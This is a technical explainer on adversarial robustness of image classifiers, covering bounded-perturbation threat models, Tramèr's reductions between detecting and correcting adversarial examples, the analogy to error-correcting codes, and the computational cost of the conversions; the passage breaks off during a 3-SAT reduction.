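# The computational cost of detecting versus correcting adversarial examples under bounded perturbations

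## Adversarial examples, detectors and the bounded-perturbation model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. A defence corrects such an input if it gives the label that the unchanged input should have had, and detects it if it declines to give a label. Florian Tramèr proved in work from 2021 and 2022 that a solution to either task yields a solution to the other, although much of the field had treated detection as easier for several years. The conversion requires extra computation, which is the subject of much of the later theory.

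Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph and GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into the categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. For each number, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction. This change matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports.

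Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such small changes are enough because their effects add up across the input. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the input has n numbers and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every number by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no single number moves by more than ε, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

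### The attacker's budget

In the bounded-perturbation model, the attacker starts from a clean input x, meaning one drawn from the natural data, and may replace it with any input x̂ whose distance from x is at most ε. ε is called the perturbation budget, and the set of all inputs within that distance of x is the ball around x. The distance limit is easy to compute, and it stands in for the condition people care about, which is that the image should still look the same. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) explain in *Feature Squeezing* that this substitution is made because human perception is hard to model or test.

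Most papers use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any number, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can change every number in the image by up to ε. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker can make a larger change in one place by making smaller changes elsewhere.

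An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps. This is the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, also has a CIFAR-10 track with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an ImageNet track with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

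Budgets measured in different distances are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Within that ℓ2 budget, an attacker can change every value by about 2.3/255, or a single value by 127/255.

The model fails if ε is too large, because the true label then no longer applies to the perturbed image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which would fool any classifier. The model also excludes some changes that people would call small, such as rotating a photograph by a few degrees, which changes many pixel values by a large amount without changing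 the subject.

### Three measures of error

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) uses three error rates, each a probability over clean inputs x with true labels y. A classifier f gives every input a label. A detector is a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, which means it rejects the input.

Risk is the ordinary error rate on clean inputs:

R(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

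Robust risk is the share of clean inputs that have at least one wrongly labelled point somewhere in the ball. The clean input is itself a point in the ball, so an ordinary mistake counts too:

R_adv(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

Robust risk with detection lets the defence reject perturbed inputs without penalty, but still requires the right label on the clean one:

R_det(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

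Subtracting each from 1 gives accuracy, robust accuracy and robust accuracy with detection.

The table applies all three to an invented detector and five clean images. Strictly, robust risk applies only to classifiers that never reject, so ⊥ counts as a wrong label in its column.

| Clean image | Output on the clean image | Outputs elsewhere in the ball | Error for risk | Error for robust risk | Error for robust risk with detection |
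|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | all cat | no | no | no |
| Ship | ship | some ship, the rest ⊥ | no | yes | no |
| Frog | frog | mostly ⊥, a few deer | no | yes | yes |
| Truck | ⊥ | all ⊥ | yes | yes | yes |
| Dog | cat | some cat, some dog | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | | | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The option to reject makes a difference only for the ship image. The detector rejects nearly every point around the frog, but the frog still fails because the attacker needs only one point that is classified as "deer".

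Rejecting the clean truck input has to count against the detector, even though the detector never gives a wrong label near it. Otherwise, a detector that rejected everything would score perfectly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) make the same point in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, where they note that a defence that flags every input as an attack catches every adversarial example but is useless. They estimate that a practical detector would have to reject well under 1% of clean inputs.

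The definition is also lenient in that the detector only has to reject the perturbed inputs it would otherwise get wrong. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, recommend this standard because the better defended classifiers already label more than half of adversarial CIFAR-10 images correctly, and rejecting those would throw away correct answers.

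### Searching the ball

Robust risk depends on every point in a ball, and a ball holds far too many points to try. Researchers search for a bad point instead, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search uses the network's loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows, for each colour value, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all the values together. PGD starts at a random point in the ball and moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls the result back into the ball if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

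xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) )

Here Π projects the result back into the ball. Mądry and colleagues used up to 20 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, uses the same step size but takes 100 steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so a single adversarial example takes dozens of passes, as *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes. This is little computation for an attacker. In tests by Pang and colleagues, ten steps reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.36% to 0.22%.

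If PGD finds a point that the model misclassifies, the input counts as an error. If it finds none, one may still exist, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that gradient methods rarely miss points with much higher loss, though the experiment could not rule out isolated ones. A certified defence rules them out for a given input by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer.

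Adversarial training turns the same search into a defence. At each step of training, the developer runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the network's weights θ to favour the true labels on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem, in which δ ranges over the allowed perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. A similar network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Results have since improved, and the most robust model in Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An attacker can therefore still defeat the best listed defence on about a quarter of the images, and its clean accuracy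 is about six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model.

Detectors are also hard to test. Xu and colleagues built one that runs the classifier on the original image and on a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or some smoothing, and rejects the image if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold. A version that combined several kinds of simplification caught 85% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 from eleven known attacks, while wrongly rejecting about 5% of clean images. However, those attacks targeted only the classifier. In an adaptive attack, the designer knows the defence and, against a detector, typically adds a second term to the loss so that each gradient step pushes the image towards both a wrong label and acceptance by the detector. If the detector has no usable gradient, the designer has to devise a smooth substitute, which Carlini and Wagner describe as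 the most difficult part of the work.

Robust risk with detection depends on whether any point in the ball gets past the defence, so adaptive attacks are necessary. A fixed attack tries only a few points, chosen to fool a different system. Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they examined, most of which had performed well against fixed attacks. Xu and colleagues acknowledged this limit and left a fuller study of adaptive attackers to future work.

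### Data, running time and hardness

A defence's sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given accuracy. Its running time is the number of computing steps it takes, both in training, which happens once, and at test time, each time the finished model is used. Adversarial training adds computation only during training. With seven PGD steps, each update of the weights takes about eight gradient computations instead of the usual one, but the finished network needs no more computation to run than any other of its size. Tramèr's constructions need no new training data and do all of their extra computation at test time, in a long search for every incoming image.

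Theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size n of the input. They generally consider it efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw, which may take a long time to assemble but is quick to check. Whether a ball contains an image that the network labels differently from the ball's centre is a question of this kind. Finding such an image may take very long, but anyone who has one can confirm it by measuring its distance from the centre and running the network on both.

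A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of NP. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so many instances of an NP-hard problem may be easy.

The common gloss of "NP-hard" as "needs exponential time" is no longer safe. It relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), as the blog Computational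 Complexity explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). That grows more slowly than any true exponential but much faster than any polynomial. The refutation has no practical effect for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory.

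### Why detection looked easier

At a fixed budget ε, detection is no harder than correction. A classifier that never rejects is a special case of a detector, and its two robust risks are equal, so anyone who can correct inputs at ε can also detect them at ε. Detection intuitively seems strictly easier, because a detector only has to detect that something is wrong with an image, while a corrector has to recover what the image was.

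The attacker also seems to face a harder job, because it has to fool two systems at once. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues found that the ℓ2 perturbation an attack needed rose from 0.87 to 3.28 when it had to get past their rejector as well as their classifier. This probably overstates the rejector's benefit, because they counted an attack as successful only if the rejector gave the image a higher trust score than the median training image, which is stricter than a deployed threshold would usually be.

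Carlini and Wagner recount that researchers turned to detection because their attempts at correction kept failing. Detection also had practical advantages. Xu and colleagues mention a drone that could fly back to base when it spots an attack, and an online service that could identify malicious clients by their failed attempts. But in 2021 Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter wrote in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* that the intuition behind detection had not held up in practice, since adaptive attacks had broken most detectors.

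A run of broken detectors could mean that detection is hard, or only that the early designs were poor. To tell which, we need to know how detection and correction are related in principle. According to Tramèr, a detector with low robust risk at budget ε can be converted into a classifier that corrects perturbed inputs at budget ε/2, and a robust classifier at ε/2 can be converted into a detector at ε. Both conversions require a search at test time that nobody knows how to carry out efficiently for neural networks in general.

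## The view that detecting is nearly as hard as correcting: two reductions

A reduction turns any solution of one task into a solution of another. Tramèr presented an early version of the result at a workshop in 2021, and the 2022 conference paper contains a reduction in each direction, as Theorems 4 and 5. Both reductions run the trained model on inputs near the original input and combine the answers, without retraining the model or looking inside it.

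### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's Theorem 4 holds for any metric d. A metric is a distance that is zero only between an input and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two inputs is never more than the distance by way of a third. Suppose a detector f has risk R(f) = α and robust risk with detection R_det(f, ε) = β. Then there is a classifier g, with no option to reject, such that

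R(g) ≤ α and R_adv(g, ε/2) ≤ β

The classifier g does the following with an input x̂, which may be clean or perturbed:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the detector's label for that input.
3. If the detector rejects everything within ε/2 of x̂, output a random label.

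On clean inputs, g's error is at most R(f). When the detector accepts a clean input, g returns the same answer. A clean input that the detector rejects already counts as an error in R(f), so g cannot do worse there and may do better.

For perturbed inputs, the proof shows that whenever g fails on a clean input x at budget ε/2, the detector fails on the same x at budget ε. Let y be the true label of x, and suppose g mislabels some x̂ within ε/2 of x. The wrong label came from one of the three steps.

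- If it came from step 1, the detector itself gave x̂ a wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε/2 of x, it is also within ε, and the detector fails on x.
- If it came from step 2, the search found an input x' within ε/2 of x̂ to which the detector gives a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x') ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x') ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So x' lies in the ball of radius ε around x, and the detector fails on x.
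- If it came from step 3, the detector rejects every input within ε/2 of x̂. The clean input x is one of them, so the detector rejects x, which robust risk with detection counts as a failure.

The detector therefore fails on every clean input on which g fails, so R_adv(g, ε/2) ≤ β for any data distribution.

The last case relies on the rule that rejecting a clean input is an error. Without this rule, the theorem would fail for a detector that rejects everything, because the construction would turn that detector into a random guesser. Step 3 could return any fixed label instead of a random one, because the detector has already failed on x by then.

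The search succeeds whenever the detector handles x correctly, because x itself is then an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂. Any other input the search could find lies within ε of x, so the detector labels it y if it accepts it. The classifier can therefore use any accepted input and does not have to recover x, which would be much harder to recognise.

On CIFAR-10, for example, a detector that achieves 90% robust accuracy with detection at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would yield a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255.

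### From a classifier to a detector

Theorem 5 goes the other way. Suppose a classifier g has robust risk R_adv(g, ε/2) = β. Then there is a detector f with

R(f) ≤ β and R_det(f, ε) ≤ β

The detector runs g on the input x̂ and then searches the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for an input that g labels differently. If there is one, the detector rejects x̂. Otherwise it outputs g's label. It therefore rejects any input within ε/2 of g's decision boundary, the border between regions with different labels.

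To prove the theorem, take a clean input x with label y on which g is robust at ε/2, meaning that g outputs y everywhere within ε/2 of x. The search around x then finds no second label, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. To see that the detector also gives no wrong label within ε of x, suppose it gave some x̂ in that ball a wrong label ŷ. The detector accepts x̂ only if g outputs ŷ everywhere within ε/2 of x̂. But some point x* lies midway between x and x̂, at most ε/2 from each, so g would have to label x* both y and ŷ. This is impossible, so no such x̂ exists.

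Only Theorem 4 preserves clean accuracy. Its classifier does at least as well on clean inputs as the original detector. The detector in Theorem 5 labels a clean input correctly only if g is right throughout the surrounding ball of radius ε/2, so its clean accuracy equals the robust accuracy of g, as Tramèr points out. Theorem 5 would turn the 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues into a detector for attacks of up to 16/255, but that detector would reject at least 41.5% of clean images, which the network labels correctly but which have a wrongly labelled neighbour within 8/255. The best leaderboard model in Bunzel's survey would still give a detector that rejects at least 18% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner put the practical limit on the share of clean images rejected at well under 1%.

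Suppose we ignore clean accuracy and running time. For an acceptable error rate β, let C be the largest budget at which some classifier achieves β, and let D be the largest budget at which some detector does. Theorem 4 gives C ≥ D/2 and Theorem 5 gives D ≥ 2C, so D = 2C. Detection is therefore easier than correction at any fixed budget, as intuition suggests, but the advantage is only a factor of two in the size of the attack. Tramèr concludes that the two tasks are nearly equivalent if their computational complexity is disregarded.

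### An example with two points on a line

Suppose inputs are numbers and the only clean inputs are 0, with label A, and 10, with label B. A detector answers A for inputs from −1 to 1, answers B from 9 to 11, and rejects everything else. An attacker who starts at 0 has to reach 9 to get a wrong answer, and one who starts at 10 has to reach 1, so the detector's robust risk with detection is zero for every budget below 9.

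Take ε = 8. Theorem 4 then guarantees correction of any change up to 4, using a search of radius 4.

| Input received | Detector's output | Accepted inputs within 4 | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no search needed | A |
| 3 | ⊥ | −1 to 1, all A | A |
| 4 | ⊥ | 0 to 1, all A | A |
| 5 | ⊥ | 1 (A) and 9 (B) | ambiguous |
| 6 | ⊥ | 9 to 10, all B | B |

The ambiguity at 5 does not contradict the theorem, because 5 is more than 4 away from both clean inputs. No other method could resolve it either, because an attacker with a budget of 5 can reach that point from 0 or from 10, and a classifier can give it only one label. In this example, detection is perfect for budgets from 5 up to 9, but no classifier can correctly label every perturbed version of both clean inputs.

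The theorem's guarantee for this detector ends at 4.5, but correction only becomes impossible at 5. The gap comes from the detector's tolerance of 1 around each clean input. A search of radius 4.7 around the input 4.7 reaches 9.4, so it can return the label B even though 4.7 is closer to 0. Taking the nearest accepted input instead of an arbitrary one would fix this. A stricter detector that accepted only 0 and 10 would also fix it, because it would detect every change below 10 and the construction would then correct every change below 5.

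Theorem 5 applies, for example, to a classifier that labels inputs below 5 as A and inputs from 5 upwards as B. With ε/2 = 4, the resulting detector accepts inputs below 1 as A and inputs from 9 upwards as B, and rejects everything between. An attacker with a budget of 8 can move an input from 0 up to 8, or from 10 down to 2, and the detector rejects both results. The classifier correctly labels a clean input at 3 as A, but the input is only 2 away from the boundary at 5, so the detector rejects it and clean accuracy falls.

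### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Tramèr describes the construction in Theorem 4 as an analogue of minimum distance decoding, a connection that Alex Ozdemir suggested. Minimum distance decoding corrects a corrupted message by finding the valid message nearest to it. It comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that only a few of the possible bit strings, called codewords, are valid. Distance is usually measured as the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ.

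The [7,4] Hamming code, which Richard Hamming introduced in 1950, adds three check bits to every four message bits. Of the 128 seven-bit strings, 16 are codewords, and any two codewords differ in at least three positions. In one version of the code, the message 1011 becomes the codeword 1011010. If noise flips the third bit, the receiver gets 1001010. This is not a codeword, and the only codeword within one flip of it is 1011010, so the receiver recovers the message.

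If noise instead flips the first two bits, the receiver gets 0111010. This is not a codeword either, so the receiver can detect an error. But the nearest codeword is now 0101010, which is one flip away and stands for a different message, 0101. The code can detect any two errors but correct only one, and a receiver has to decide beforehand which to attempt.

In the terms of Theorem 4, the detector accepts codewords, rejects all other strings, and works at ε = 2. The classifier built from it corrects changes of size ε/2 = 1 by searching the strings within one flip of the received string. More generally, a code whose codewords differ in at least m positions detects m − 1 errors and corrects half that number, rounded down. A single parity bit gives m = 2, which detects one error and corrects none.

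The geometry is the same for images. If a detector works on two clean inputs with different labels at budget ε, those inputs must be more than ε apart, since otherwise an attacker could turn one into the other. Their balls of radius ε/2 therefore cannot overlap, and each point in either ball has only one correct label.

Classification differs from decoding in two ways, however. The designer of a code chooses where the codewords go, but nobody chooses the distances between photographs. Clean images with the same label can also be arbitrarily close together, because a classifier has to recover only the label. The procedure in Theorem 4 can therefore accept any input that the search returns, while a decoder looks for the nearest codeword.

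### Distances without midpoints, and adversarial patches

Tramèr states both theorems for an arbitrary metric. The proof of Theorem 4 uses only the properties of a metric, so it holds for any metric. The proof of Theorem 5 also needs a point x* within ε/2 of both x and x̂. The average of the two inputs is always such a point for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances, but some metrics have no such point.

The smallest counterexample has two possible inputs, the bits 0 and 1, under Hamming distance. Both are clean and equally common, 0 has label A, and 1 has label B. A classifier that labels both correctly has zero robust risk at budget 1/2, because flipping the bit requires a budget of 1. Theorem 5 with ε = 1 would then imply that some detector has zero robust risk with detection at budget 1. But the construction gives a detector that never rejects, since the ball of radius 1/2 around each bit contains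 only that bit. An attacker with a budget of 1 can therefore flip the bit and get the wrong label every time.

No detector can succeed on both of the clean inputs 0 and 1, because succeeding on 0 requires it not to answer B on 1, while succeeding on 1 requires it to answer B there. Every detector therefore fails on at least half of the clean inputs, so this is a counterexample to the theorem as stated, not just to its proof.

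The same problem arises whenever the attacker can make only whole changes and the budget is an odd number of them. If an attacker may replace one word in a sentence, robustness at budget 1/2 covers only the original sentence, because half a replacement is impossible. The theorem does apply with a budget of two words, because the sentence with only one of the two replacements is a midpoint. For 8-bit images, the same problem arises at an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255 if only whole colour steps count as inputs. Neural networks also accept values between the steps, so the theorem still applies if the classifier's robustness covers those values too.

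Later papers include the condition in their assumptions. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the distance comes from a norm, so halving the difference between two inputs halves the distance. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) replaces the ball with a general set of allowed perturbations. It defines a half of this set as a smaller set that gives exactly the full set when applied twice, and a third as one that does so when applied three times. Its own theorem applies only where a third exists.

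Adversarial patches are also a problem for Theorem 4. In a patch attack, the attacker may change the pixels in one small region by any amount. The natural measure of a patch's size is the number of adjoining pixels in it, and Tramèr notes that this measure does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker puts a square patch of 25 pixels in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image. The search in Theorem 4 then changes another 25 pixels in the bottom right corner and finds an image that the detector accepts. The smallest square that covers both changed corners is the whole image of 1,024 pixels. A guarantee against single patches of up to 50 pixels does not cover this image, so the detector's label for it could be wrong.

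One could repair the argument by defining the distance between two images as the number of patches needed to turn one into the other, which is a metric. Theorem 4 then converts a detector that withstands any two patches into a classifier that corrects any one patch. But if the detector withstands only one patch, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the classifier can correct any, because ε/2 is then half a patch.

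### When rejecting a slightly changed input has a cost

The factor of two also depends on what counts as an error. Chen and colleagues argue that a detector should be penalized for rejecting inputs with tiny changes, because rejection often causes problems in practice. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, for example, a person may need to step in. Chen and colleagues examined CCAT, a detector that rejects inputs on which the network's confidence is low, on MNIST handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, it had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection and rejected only 1.82% of clean images. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected some perturbation of size 0.02 or less.

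They therefore introduce a fraction a between 0 and 1, and count a rejection as an error if the attacker has moved the input by no more than aε. With a = 0 this is robust risk with detection, and with a = 1 it is ordinary robust risk. They then generalise the construction in Theorem 5, for tasks with two labels, by rejecting inputs within sε of the classifier's decision boundary, where s is also a fraction that the designer can choose. The detector's error is at most the classifier's robust risk at budget

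ε' = max{ (a + s)ε, (1 − s)ε }

Each term corresponds to one way the detector can fail. If the detector rejects an input that has moved by at most aε, the boundary is within sε of that input, and so within (a + s)ε of the clean input. If the detector accepts an input on the wrong side of the boundary, that input is more than sε past it. The attacker has moved the input by at most ε, so the boundary is within (1 − s)ε of the clean input.

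A larger s protects better against wrong labels but causes more penalized rejections. The best choice is s = (1 − a)/2, which makes the two terms equal and gives ε' = (1 + a)ε/2. With a = 0 the classifier needs to be robust only at ε/2, as in Theorem 5. With a = 1/2 it needs 3ε/4, and with a = 1 it needs the full ε, so the option to reject no longer helps. Chen and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for every a there are data on which no detector can beat it. Detection thus has its full twofold advantage only when rejecting perturbed inputs carries no penalty.

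### Which limits on classifiers also apply to detectors

Theorem 4 can also transfer impossibility results from classifiers to detectors. Suppose someone has proved that no classifier can achieve a certain combination of clean and robust accuracy at budget ε. Then no detector can achieve the same combination at 2ε, because it would yield such a classifier. This works only if the original result covers every classifier, including very slow ones.

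Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove a result of this kind for an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one number that equals the label with probability 95%, and d others that are only weakly related to it. Each weak number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. If η is at least 3/√d, the average of the weak numbers predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy. But an attacker who can change each number by 2η can shift the mean of every weak one from ηy to −ηy, so that they favour the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against this attacker, so one that is right on 99% of clean inputs has robust accuracy of at most 19%.

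By Theorem 4, a detector with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy with detection at a budget of 4η, twice the original. Tramèr's paper states this corollary with half the original budget, which appears to be a slip. At half the budget, η, the attacker can only move the centre of the weak numbers to zero, so a classifier that uses their average still gets half of the inputs right. Every classifier is also a detector, so a 19% limit can't hold at that budget.

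Lower bounds on sample complexity also apply to detectors, because the construction turns a trained detector into a classifier without further examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two classes of points in d dimensions, each drawn from a spherical Gaussian. They choose the variance so that one training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on clean inputs. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, they prove that every learning algorithm has a robust error of nearly one half if it has fewer than ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant factor. About ε²√d examples are enough, so for a constant budget the data requirement grows roughly as √d. A method that learned good detectors at 2ε from fewer examples than the lower bound would also give good classifiers at ε, so the same bound applies to detectors at twice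 the budget.

Another result in the same paper shows why the limit has to cover every classifier. Schmidt and colleagues also study data in which every number is +1 or −1, and show that linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. Nonlinear classifiers do not, because rounding each number to +1 or −1 before classifying is enough. The limit on linear classifiers does not transfer through Theorem 4, because the search generally produces a nonlinear classifier, even from a linear detector.

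Tramèr also lists a trade-off between robustness to different types of perturbation among the results that carry over. This case needs more care, because an attacker who can choose between an ℓ∞ change and an ℓ1 change (which limits the sum of all changes) may use one while the search uses the other. The resulting input can lie outside both balls that the detector's guarantee covers.

Theorem 5 has helped to produce a positive result about how much training data robust learning needs. Palumbo and colleagues consider a learner that receives the whole batch of unlabelled, possibly perturbed test inputs before labelling any of them. Montasser and colleagues had shown that the number of training examples such a learner needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension of the classifiers it considers, which is the largest number of points that those classifiers can label in every possible way. For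 ordinary robust learning, the known bound on this number grows exponentially with the VC dimension. However, the earlier theorem requires at least one of the classifiers to be perfectly robust at 2ε. By adding a rejection option, Palumbo and colleagues reduce this to 2ε/3, again for two labels.

The proof uses a point z that lies a third of the way from the clean input x to the perturbed input x̂. The learner looks for a classifier that gives the correct label everywhere within ε/3 of z, then rejects x̂ if the classifier gives more than one label within ε/3 of x̂. Since z and x̂ are at most 2ε/3 apart, the balls of radius ε/3 around them share a point. If the learner accepts x̂, the classifier gives the same label to x̂, the shared point and z, so the label is correct. But because the learner knows only x̂, it has to look for a classifier that is robust around every possible z. There may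 be none, in which case the guarantee is empty.

Theorem 4 does not transfer hardness results that depend on limited computation between detection and correction. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes a construction in which each input carries a digital signature and the classifier rejects inputs whose signature is invalid. A polynomial-time attacker cannot forge signatures under standard cryptographic assumptions, but an attacker with unlimited time can. Robust risk with detection counts every bad point in the ball, however hard it is to find, so this detector has a high risk in Tramèr's sense and the theorem gives no guarantee for it. The unlimited search in step 2 could return an input with a forged signature and a wrong label.

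The obstacle is different for tasks in which robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) ask a learner to distinguish random strings of bits from the output of a generator that imitates randomness. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number can do this quickly, even after large perturbations. A modest number of examples contains enough information to identify the right classifier, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time learner can do much better than chance. If someone found a fast way to learn detectors for such a task, Theorem 4 would turn them into classifiers that need a very slow search at test time, which would not contradict a result that rules out only fast methods.

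Good detectors are also hard to learn in this task, but for a more direct reason. A detector must label clean inputs correctly, and no fast learner can do even that. Bubeck and colleagues also mention a variant in which an extra number attached to each input reveals the label, which makes clean inputs easy, but an attacker can flip that number within the budget. In this variant, a good detector would give a fast classifier, because one could run the detector with each of the two values of the extra number and take whichever label it gives. This is the search of Theorem 4 with only two candidates.

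## Why the reductions are too slow to run

Tramèr's constructions add computation only at test time. The detector in Theorem 5 has to complete its search for every image it accepts. The classifier in Theorem 4 searches only when the underlying detector rejects an image, so it classifies most clean images at ordinary speed. But an attacker can trigger the search at will by sending images that the detector rejects.

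The two constructions also differ when the search stops early. In Theorem 4, an accepted image found by a partial search is as good as one found by a full search, and a search that finds nothing only leaves the input image uncorrected. In Theorem 5, a partial search that misses a second label can let a wrongly labelled image through.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector works at a budget of 8/255, and we want to use it to correct changes of up to 4/255. The search can raise or lower each of the image's 3,072 colour values by up to four levels, or leave it alone, so each value has nine options. There are therefore 9^3072 candidate images, or about 10^2931 (fewer if some values are already close to 0 or 255). A computer that ran the detector on a trillion images a second would need about 10^2912 years to try them all.

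Random sampling is no better. Even if the detector accepts every image whose values are all within one level of the clean image's, those 3^3072 images (about 10^1466) make up at most one in 10^1466 of the candidates.

Knowing how a classifier computes its answer can make a large ball quick to search. For example, a linear classifier with two labels picks the label by the sign of its weighted total. An attacker with a budget of ε/2 can change that total by at most ε/2 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The detector in Theorem 5 can therefore reject whenever the total is at most that far from zero, which takes a single pass over the 3,072 weights.

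Tramèr's constructions use no such knowledge, and in the worst case a method that uses only the model's outputs cannot avoid exhaustive search. If a detector accepts only one image in the ball, each failed attempt rules out only one candidate, so a method with no prior information about the clean image has to try about half of the 10^2931 candidates on average. A faster conversion would have to use the model's internal structure, as the shortcut for linear classifiers does.

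### Attacking a neural network is NP-complete

For neural networks in general, examining the network's internals probably does not help enough. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) studied ReLU networks, which consist of additions, multiplications by constants, and the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Their attack problem is to decide, given an input x, a budget ε and a network f, whether some x' within ε of x has f(x') ≠ f(x). They proved that this problem is NP-complete.

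It belongs to NP because anyone who has x' can check it quickly. To prove that it is NP-hard, Marro and Lombardi translated 3-SAT into it. Slightly simplified, the translation works as follows:

1. Build logic gates. Inputs have limited precision, so different values are at least some gap μ apart. The expression step(z) = (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ))/μ equals 0 if z is zero or less, and 1 if z is μ or more. The network can then compute "not a" as 1 − a, "a or b" as step(a + b), and "a and b" as step(a + b − 1).
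2. Encode the variables. The starting image has one colour value for each variable in the formula, all set to 1/2, a uniform grey. In any other image, a value above 1/2 stands for "true" and any other value for "false".
3. Choose the labels. The network gives the grey image the label 0. It gives any other image the label 1 if the encoded variables satisfy the formula, and 0 if they do not.

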